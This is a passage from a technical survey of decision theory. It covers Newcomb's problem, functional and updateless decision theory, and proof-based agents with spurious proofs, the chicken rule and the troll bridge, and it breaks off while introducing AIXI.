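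Ellery Eells had drawn a different graph, in which an unknown factor separately affects the prediction and the agent's decision state. Since the agent knows its own decision state, it learns nothing more about the unknown factor from its act, so it should two-box. Eells's graph is right if the predictor knows about the agent's upbringing, and Spohn's is right if the predictor can tell what the agent has decided.

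In the usual story, however, the agent starts deliberating only in front of the boxes, which is too late to affect the prediction. Spohn replies that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. It is least convincing for an agent that has never considered such a problem and reasons its way to one-boxing on the spot. The predictor could not have observed a commitment in that agent, though she could have observed the way of reasoning that would lead to one.

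### The output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the agent should treat its way of reasoning as the thing it controls. They describe a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. In *functional decision theory*, the agent asks which output of this function would have the best results, assuming that everything that depends on the output changes with it.

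They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Their outputs are logically dependent, since anyone who knows one can derive the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, by contrast, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the color of the other.

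The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000 dollars, and if both defect, each gets 1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, both defect, because defecting earns 1,000 dollars more whatever the other does. Under functional decision theory, both cooperate, because each treats the two choices as outputs of one function. Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem in the same way, because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's function. In the smoking lesion problem, a functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion has no such model.

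They support the distinction with an argument about commitments. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would accept a binding commitment to one-box, because it would affect the prediction. They would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it wouldn't change whether they have the lesion. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters to decisions. But a causal decision theorist can accept this and still two-box, because a choice made after the prediction can't affect it.

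The theory faces a difficulty because logic settles what a function returns. If the agent's function in fact returns "one box", then imagining that it returns "two boxes" is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory is that it lacks a good account of such reasoning. They considered asking the agent to imagine that it used a different function. But the agent would also have to imagine the predictor predicting as if the original function behaved like the new one, which brings back the same difficulty. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended the theory in a philosophy journal, and it also relies on subjunctive dependence.

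### The rival choices in one diagram

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories in a graph that includes mechanisms. D is the choice, P the prediction and U the money, and the agent's policy is $\tilde D$. The policy affects the choice directly, and affects the prediction by way of the predictor's mechanism:

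$$\tilde D \to D \to U, \qquad \tilde D \to \tilde P \to P \to U.$$

An evidential decision theorist conditions on the decision $D$, which gives information about the policy $\tilde D$ and therefore about the prediction. A causal decision theorist intervenes on $D$, which cuts the arrow from $\tilde D$ to $D$, so $D$ gives no information about the prediction. A functional decision theorist intervenes on $\tilde D$, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

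A second version of the problem, in which both boxes are transparent, separates the theories further. The predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Once an agent has seen the million, its own choice tells it nothing more about whether the money is there, so evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so they average 11,000 dollars. An agent that would take only the second box on seeing it full averages 990,010 dollars, which includes the thousand it takes in the rare cases when that box is empty.

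To arrive at that policy, the agent has to evaluate whole policies without considering what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory that works this way *updateless*. The wording of the predictor's rule also matters. If the predictor predicted the choice itself, an agent that one-boxed only when the second box was empty would falsify every prediction. A graph of that version would contain a loop between D and P, which disappears if the prediction depends on the policy instead.

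The twins show that "intervening on the policy" can mean two things. Suppose both run programs compiled from the same source code. An experimenter could change the agent's compiled program and leave the twin's alone, or could change how the source code compiles everywhere. In the first case the source code is a common cause of two separate policies, and in the second an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical. Combining these distinctions gives six theories:

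| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | act as evidence, given what it sees | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | act's physical effects, given what it sees | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | act's logical effects, given what it sees | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | policy as evidence | one box | one box | cooperate |
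| Updateless causal | policy's physical effects | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | policy's logical effects | one box | one box | cooperate |

In both versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent can therefore justify one-boxing without any logical notion of causality, as long as it evaluates its policy. With the twins, an agent that treats its act or policy as evidence can also cooperate without such a notion, but an agent that reasons by intervening needs one to justify cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues find an "epistemic problem" in functional decision theory, which relies on such a notion. An experimenter can, in principle, measure the physical effects of acts or policies by randomly assigning them to similar agents, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to measure the effects of changing a function's output. They suggest that updateless evidential decision theory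 is probably an adequate substitute, since it requires only observed correlations and seems to differ from functional decision theory only on disputed problems such as the smoking lesion.

The choice of node also affects incentive analysis. An agent that evaluates policies has a reason to influence the prediction, but with D as the decision, the usual criterion finds no such incentive because no path runs from D to P. Kenton and colleagues warn against trusting a missing path when a chance node's mechanism responds to the agent's policy, as P's does here. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work analysed the incentives of agents that follow causal decision theory, and that other agents will face different incentives.

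An experimenter could partly identify the kind of agent by having the predictor fill the box by coin toss and telling the agent so. A causal decision theorist would two-box either way. An agent that had been one-boxing because of the predictor would switch to two-boxing. A switch would show that the agent takes its link to the prediction into account, but not whether it does so by evaluating policies or by treating its act as evidence.

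### Whether there is a fact about the function

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it may be indeterminate which function a physical process computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function if people there use it to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the calculators determines which. Similarly, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's function depends on how someone interprets the simulation, so functional decision theory recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

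Yudkowsky and Soares had said they were agnostic about what computations are. Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's post, replied that the problems behind the indeterminacy seem to affect other decision theories too, and that functional decision theory is an attempt to address them directly. For example, evidential decision theory has trouble with an agent that is a computer program and can prove too much about its own actions. But the indeterminacy isn't resolved by showing that other theories face the same problems. The mechanised graph helps more, at least with Newcomb's problem. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain, the agent's policy physically affected the prediction, so there is no need to ask whether the scanner computes the same function. MacAskill's objection still applies to the twins, because neither twin's policy physically affects the other's.

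MacAskill also points out that a predictor may not represent the agent's function at all. The predictor might rely only on where the agent comes from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend two-boxing, although the intuition in favour of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. Demski suggested that defenders of the theory could accept this recommendation. An agent that evaluates the physical effects of its policy would also two-box, because changing its policy would not change its nationality. That seems right, since a Scot who resolved to two-box would still find the million.

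A related objection is that functional decision theory's recommendations can change abruptly. Suppose a physical factor makes people likely to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. If the factor does so directly, the theory recommends two-boxing. If a middleman detects the factor and then fills the box, the theory presumably recommends one-boxing. MacAskill asks why the middleman should make a difference, and how sophisticated the middleman must be to count as a predictor. Evaluating the physical effects of policies avoids this jump, because all that matters is whether the money depends on the agent's policy. As that dependence weakens, the advantage of one-boxing shrinks. If the prediction matches the policy with probability a, the advantage is 1,000,000(2a − 1) − 1,000 dollars, which reaches zero at a = 0.5005.

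Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), asks why the agent should suppose something impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so on an ordinary understanding of such suppositions, the opaque box would be both empty and full if the function returned something it doesn't. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible. This would work for Newcomb's problem, where it amounts to supposing a different policy. It is less clear that this would work for the twins, because an agent of a different kind might no longer be the other's twin.

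### What counts as doing better

The other main objection is that functional decision theory can recommend an option that the agent knows to be worse. In MacAskill's example, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right costs 100 dollars. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. Functional decision theory recommends Left because, if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that an agent that knows what each option leads to should take the better one.

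Demski defends the recommendation by evaluating policies from before the prediction. An agent whose policy is to take Left loses nothing except once in a trillion trillion times, whereas one whose policy is to take Right always pays 100 dollars. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that theories should be judged by how agents fare under that account. Another commenter noticed that the story omits what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb in Left, an agent that sees one can tell that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent may take Right.

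In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. A reader replied that a victim who refuses is probably only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations, and Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real.

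He accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it, and admits that he can't prove this test is the right one. He adds that an engineer could get similar benefits by building an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about others, or is too proud to pay blackmailers.

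Schwarz argues that even the population average doesn't always favour functional decision theory. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The theory recommends that he have children, because if it recommended otherwise he would probably not exist. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this conclusion and argues that successful agents would have children. A man who considered only the physical effects of his own policy could decide against having children, since his policy doesn't affect his father's.

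These disagreements depend on whether a decision theory should evaluate acts or policies. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to both. He holds that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even when the right kind of person to be is a cooperator. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) takes the stricter view that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reader of that post objected that this settles the dispute by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse between fixed intuitions and proposes treating theories like functional decision theory as accounts of commitment. On that reading, an agent could have good reason to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, even if two-boxing would be the better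 act for an uncommitted agent.

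## Finding the agent's choice inside a program

Functional decision theory still lacks a good account of what would happen if the agent's function returned a different output. Several years before Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the theory, contributors to the web forum LessWrong studied a version of this problem simple enough to treat with formal proofs. They replaced the causal graph with a program that computes a payoff and contains the agent's own program somewhere inside it. Nothing in the larger program labels the agent's decision, so the agent has to work out which parts of the calculation depend on its choice.

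### A world that contains a copy

Consider a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its twin. The agent gets 3 if both cooperate (C), 1 if both defect (D), 5 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. The following program computes its payoff:

```
def world():
    mine = agent()
    other = twin()
    if mine == "C" and other == "C": return 3
    if mine == "D" and other == "D": return 1
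    if mine == "D" and other == "C": return 5
    return 0
```

The program agent() returns C or D. An engineer wrote twin() by renaming the variables in agent() and reordering its steps, but it returns the same result. None of the three programs takes any input, and the agent has the full text of all of them, including its own.

The obvious way to compare the two actions is to replace world()'s call to agent() with C and run the program, then do the same with D. This leaves the call to twin() unchanged, so defecting scores higher whatever the twin does. An agent that uses this method defects, its twin does too, and world() returns 1. An agent that recognised both calls as its own output would replace both and cooperate.

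| What the agent edits | Payoff for C | Payoff for D |
|---|---|---|
| Its own call, if the twin cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Its own call, if the twin defects | 0 | 1 |
| Both calls | 3 | 1 |

Searching the text more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that a programmer can replace a call to a program with that program's code. If the programmer does this to both calls, neither name appears in world(), and no single element can be identified as the control variable.

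Including an explicit input for the agent's action can be misleading too. In one of Nesov's versions of Newcomb's problem, the world program takes the action as an input but computes the prediction with a separately written program. Someone who varied only the input would conclude that the agent has no control over the prediction. Nesov recommends filling in all the inputs, forgetting where they were, and working out the dependence from scratch.

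Programs that try to recognise one another face the same difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading their opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own, so changing one variable name in one of two CliqueBots makes both defect. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose text looks nothing like its own.

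No general method can determine whether two programs return the same value, because it could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. An agent can still search for proofs that two programs agree, although it will miss some pairs that do. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* uses a separate component, called a "correlator", to search for proofs up to a fixed length.

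### Choosing by proof

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, proposed an agent that reasons about the world program as a whole:

1. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
2. It picks the statement with the highest u.
3. It returns the action a in that statement.

In the twin problem, the agent can prove from the two texts that twin() returns whatever agent() returns. It follows that world() returns 3 if agent() returns C, and 1 if agent() returns D. The agent proves both statements without needing to know in advance what it will return, and it cooperates. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, where the same search leads the agent to one-box.

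A commenter asked what this method adds to the simpler one of substituting each action at every call to agent(). Slepnev conceded that it adds little unless the world contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value. He called it completely impractical and said he had wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider what would follow from different actions.

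It is surprising that this works, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Because the agent returns C, "if agent() returns D, then world() returns 1" is true, but so is "if agent() returns D, then world() returns 1,000,000". An agent that proved the second statement would defect.

Slepnev argues that the agent can't prove the second statement if its axioms are sound (prove only truths). If the agent proved two different payoffs for defecting, it could deduce that it doesn't defect, and from that it could prove any payoff for defecting, including one higher than 3. It would then defect, so its axioms would have proved something false. The argument assumes that the length limit allows these extra steps.

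The agent can't use this argument to work out that it will cooperate, because it would have to know that its axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. As far as the agent can prove, both actions remain possible.

### How a program without inputs can depend on the agent

Because world() has no inputs, its code fully determines its output. If the agent cooperates, world() returns 3 and could not have returned anything else. Nesov nevertheless describes the agent as controlling world(). The agent usually can't work out the output before it decides, but it can make the statement "agent() returns C" true by returning C. It has already proved that this statement implies a payoff of 3, so choosing its action also determines the payoff. Nesov calls this *ambient control* because the agent affects whatever follows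 from its decision, rather than acting from one particular place.

Unlike a causal arrow, this kind of logical dependence belongs to the way a value is computed, and it can't be seen from the value alone. A program containing only the line "return 3" has the same output as world(), but the agent would find a payoff of 3 for both actions and have no reason to prefer either.

Logical dependence also varies with what someone has worked out. A person who has seen the result of running world() can prove "if agent() returns D, then world() returns 3", because the conclusion is true whatever the agent does. To that person, the payoff no longer seems to depend on the choice. In the mouse example, by contrast, someone who has seen where the mouse ended up can still say that its choice of direction affected its position.

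### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's argument shows that the agent gets the payoff it expects from the action it takes. A commenter on his post noted that the same reasoning doesn't show that a rejected action would have brought the payoff the agent assigned to it. If an agent assigns too low a payoff to its best action, it will reject that action and never discover the error.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns the amount it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search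 is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays more.

The reason is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

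1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will eventually find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's system can carry out this reasoning itself.
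5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, but the statement that taking the $10 brings nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking time doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

The same thing can happen with the twins, so recognising the copy is not enough to secure cooperation. Suppose an agent defects if it proves "if I defect I get 1, and if I cooperate I get 0". Finding a proof would make the agent and its twin both defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a long enough search again finds the proof, and each twin gets 1 when both could have had 3.

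People don't seem to have this trouble when choosing between $5 and $10. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant, Demski suggests that somebody who is sure of taking the $10 may also believe absurd things about taking the $5, such as that it would mean they had gone blind. These beliefs do no harm because they concern the worse option, whereas the agent in the example has an absurd belief about the better one.

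The example depends on an agent that takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is a slight cheat. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that a more sensible design can fail too. Slepnev's agent checks a proof supplied by another program and acts on it if it validly shows that one action is best. A malicious program can always supply a valid proof that the $5 is best, by the same argument from Löb's theorem.

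It could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The ordinary proof that the $10 is better has to go through this calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that looks first at the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead of $10, the same agent might correctly take the $5, but for a spurious reason.

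Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the danger. The commenter who made the point about rejected actions also imagined a world that gives a reward of 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent's reasoning module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 brings 1" and to "action 2 brings 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true. Checking the statements for accuracy would therefore never reveal that relying on them left the agent with 995 less than it could have had.

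Banning all self-referential proofs would also prevent some cooperation between programs that Löb's theorem makes possible. A DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. A proof that two DupocBots both cooperate would therefore make them do so, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that such a proof exists if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues include this result in a framework that they checked in the proof language Lean. Levine gives the same account of a program called FairBot, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) analyses a family of such programs with the logic of provability.

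### Acting against a proof of one's own action

Every spurious proof in these examples relies on the agent not taking some action. Nesov therefore proposed that an agent should immediately take any action that it proves it won't take. Researchers call this the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses the rule in an agent that follows three steps:

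1. If the agent's axioms prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff for each action by proving "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If it can't do so for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. To learn whether a statement has a proof, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program searching for one would stop. Unlike Slepnev's first agent, this one therefore doesn't need a maximum proof length, which Slepnev called a magic constant because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

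In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the axioms proved that taking the $10 brings $0. According to the world's code, taking it brings $10. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so by step 1 the agent would take it, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. If the axioms are sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. In the twin problem, it finds payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

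If the axioms are sound, the agent never acts on step 1. The rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do, much as a driver might deter a passenger from predicting the next turn by promising to do the opposite of whatever the passenger predicts.

The oracle can't exist, so the model only shows what would count as a good choice. It also requires a provable payoff for every action. Slepnev says that this requirement often isn't met in games between players who aren't alike, and that he had no good solution for those games. In the discussion of the post, one participant called the symmetric prisoner's dilemma trivial for such agents and a game between different algorithms moderately difficult, but saw "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

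### The order of the search

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out when an agent without the chicken rule goes wrong. This agent also has an oracle. For each action, it goes down a list of possible payoffs, asks the oracle whether "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable, and records the first payoff for which it is. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

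If the agent's axioms prove that it won't take an action, they also prove every payoff for that action, so the agent records the first payoff on that action's list. Otherwise it records the true payoff. The outcome depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry of each list.

For example, suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. Such a proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem one exists. If the list for the $10 starts with 10 instead, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would lead it to record 10 and take the $10, so the argument fails. If ties go to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first entry for the $10 is lower than both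 5 and the first entry for the $5.

The safe order starts every list with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity. The agent would then take any action it could prove it won't take, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other order guarantees the best action in every world when the designer knows only the possible actions and payoffs.

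In these worlds the payoff depends only on the agent's action, so the agent could avoid the problem by substituting each action for its own output. Benson-Tilsen studies the harder method because an agent will need something like it to recognise copies of itself by deduction.

Even so, Benson-Tilsen considers the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that reasons with probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only give such actions an infinitely small probability.

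### Adding a little randomness

An agent that sometimes acts at random can't prove which action it will take, so randomness might seem able to replace the chicken rule. One commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post suggested that an agent should always give each action at least a tiny probability and look for proofs of how its expected payoff varies with the probabilities it chooses.

Garrabrant answered with a version of the five-and-ten problem that includes a twin. The twin runs the same code and faces the same two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. An agent that treats the twin's choice as the same as its own finds an expected payoff of

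$$10p + 5(1 - p) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest at p = 1. But the agent might also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5. It then gets $5 if it does the same and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. If the agent falls back on the $5 when it has two conflicting formulas, both of them take the $5, which completes the argument that the twin does.

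The agent in this example rejects a proof about its own action but accepts one about the twin's. Garrabrant concludes that the proposal relies on somebody having already drawn a line between the agent and its environment. The commenter replied that the twin would also act at random, so the agent couldn't prove what the twin would do either. If each deviates from its intended choice with a tiny probability ε, the expected payoff from both intending to take the $10 is 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is almost 10. This reply works if every copy has the randomness and the agent takes it into account. When somebody suggested a similar fix for the halting-oracle model, Slepnev objected that the copies would need correlated random numbers, which he thought unrealistic in the prisoner's dilemma.

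### The troll bridge

The chicken rule has its own problem, which Demski (2019) presents as a story in *Troll Bridge* and credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. In the first version of the story, crossing counts as dumb if the agent's axioms are inconsistent.

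The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing brings −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing brings 0 or 10. My axioms would then give two different payoffs for something I actually do, so they would be inconsistent.
3. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would bring −10.
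4. So if I can prove that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that it does.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision to wade, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove its axioms consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe.

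In a second version the decision is wrong too. The agent maximises expected utility, and its chicken rule tells it to cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. By a similar argument, the agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. Because it is certain, it would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001 units of utility and a safe crossing gained it 10.

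Experience doesn't help the agent either. Suppose it sometimes crosses at random, and the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. According to Demski, an agent that gradually learns which mathematical statements to believe may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

Designers therefore have to choose between agents that are vulnerable to spurious proofs and agents that follow the chicken rule but refuse to cross the bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs the much more common problem, so dropping the rule would do more harm than good unless something else replaced it.

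One proposal was to compare proof lengths, on the idea that an action's genuine consequences are easier to prove than its spurious ones. Slepnev objected that somebody could design a formal system in which the spurious consequences had shorter proofs. Eisenstat originally devised the troll problem as an argument against this idea. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an early version without the troll, in which one action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other yields 5.

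A reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own axioms are consistent, but only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Otherwise the player could avoid a good move only because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because the player always avoided it. The analogy fits the second version best, where the agent gives up a large gain to avoid a tiny loss. Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common, and uses the case to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

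### Making the source code depend on the policy

Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, questions a step that leads to these problems. A robot learns that its source code is a program called A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A with the same observations and sees that A returns X, but it still believes it could have taken action Y. A world in which A returns Y on those observations is contradictory. Taylor thinks there can be no good theory of such worlds, and offers two ways to do without them.

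The first, which Taylor calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot didn't know what it would do, it could use statements such as "if I take Y, I get 5" to decide. Proof-based agents decide this way. But once someone knows what the robot does, every such statement about the other action becomes trivially true. One agent therefore has trouble judging whether another chose well, because the two know different things. The approach also leaves the agent open to spurious proofs and probably requires the chicken rule.

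Taylor's second proposal, *policy-dependent source code*, starts from the fact that a program can have only one policy. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been too. It would have read that its code was some other program, B, which involves no contradiction. The drawback is that what the robot reads depends on what it would do afterwards, and the past would also have been different, since the programmers would have written B.

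Taylor argues that this deals with the five-and-ten problem without the chicken rule. The spurious proof relies on the agent's code making it take the $5. An agent that considers taking the $10 supposes it has different code, to which the proof doesn't apply. It can then consider what the $10 is worth.

The proposal doesn't yet include a rule for copies. One commenter suggested the smallest possible change, in which B is the same as A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea. In the twin problem, if both programs actually cooperate, changing only the agent in this way leaves the twin cooperating, so the agent compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating. If the change instead starts with the engineers who produced both programs, the twin changes too, and the agent compares 1 for defecting with 3 for cooperating. The modeller still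 has to decide how far back the change goes, which is the original question of whether to edit one call or both.

Demski objected that the proposal only moves the difficulty from what the code returns to how the programmers came to write it. He was more worried about how strange the imagined worlds might be. Suppose an agent faces the same choice repeatedly and has learned that going left brings 10 and going right brings 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite what it has learned. A world that produces such code could differ from the real one in many ways, and going right might bring 100 there. The agent would then go right for a reward that exists only in the imagined world. Demski thought that if going right brought an unusually high reward in one in ten of these worlds, the agent might never learn to go left more than 90% of the time, though he admitted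 that he was guessing how it would reason.

Taylor agreed that this is a problem but thought the alternative was worse. When going left is obviously better, it is stranger to suppose that a program built to find the best action returns "right" than that the agent isn't running such a program. Taylor also compared the situation to the smoking lesion problem, where an agent likewise treats its choice as a sign of what kind of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the way he had described.

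The troll bridge may also remain a problem. An agent whose code contains an exception that makes it cross could count as crossing for a dumb reason, and the troll could punish it. Taylor acknowledged that the theory was far from worked out, but thought it more promising than a theory of contradictory worlds, which faces an obstacle in logic. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than it seemed when the post came out.

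## Agents that are part of the world they model

Slepnev's agents can read the full text of the program that contains them, but a robot or an animal never has a complete description of its world, and no text marks where it ends and the world begins. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Most methods for identifying decisions assume an agent like Alexei.

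Emmy has no controller, which makes it hard to choose a decision node. She affects her surroundings through her movements, but also through her warmth, her noise and what other people expect of her. Nothing in the physics singles out one of these as her output. A button press is an input to the game, so Alexei can ask what the game would do with a different one, whereas Emmy's choice is just another fact about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't do A, she can't calculate how likely B would be if she did, because

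$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

An intervention avoids the division by replacing whatever sets A, but somebody must first have picked out A as the variable to replace.

Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate model of it. Kenton and colleagues assume in their proof that agents respond optimally to any change an experimenter makes, which no agent of limited size could do in a large enough world. A large world can also contain copies of her and people who predict her, which makes it hard to separate her policy from the environment. As with the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter who changes Emmy's policy has to decide whether a copy's policy changes too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a robot with a copy might think it controls both bodies or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

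The world can also change the parts that make up an agent. In the tilted-floor test, the mouse always slid to the right, and its policy was supposed to stay the same when the cheese moved to the left. But a real mouse would then rarely eat. If hunger left it too weak to set off to the right, its policy would change, and the procedure would fail to identify its direction as a decision.

Parts of an agent can have their own goals, which makes agents hard to count. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time making money, and creates a subsystem that does only that. There are then two agents with different goals, though a modeller might have represented them as one. A system that searches a large enough range of programs might create such a subsystem by accident.

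### An agent that acts from outside

Demski and Garrabrant's clearest example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step k, AIXI takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. If the last step is m, it chooses

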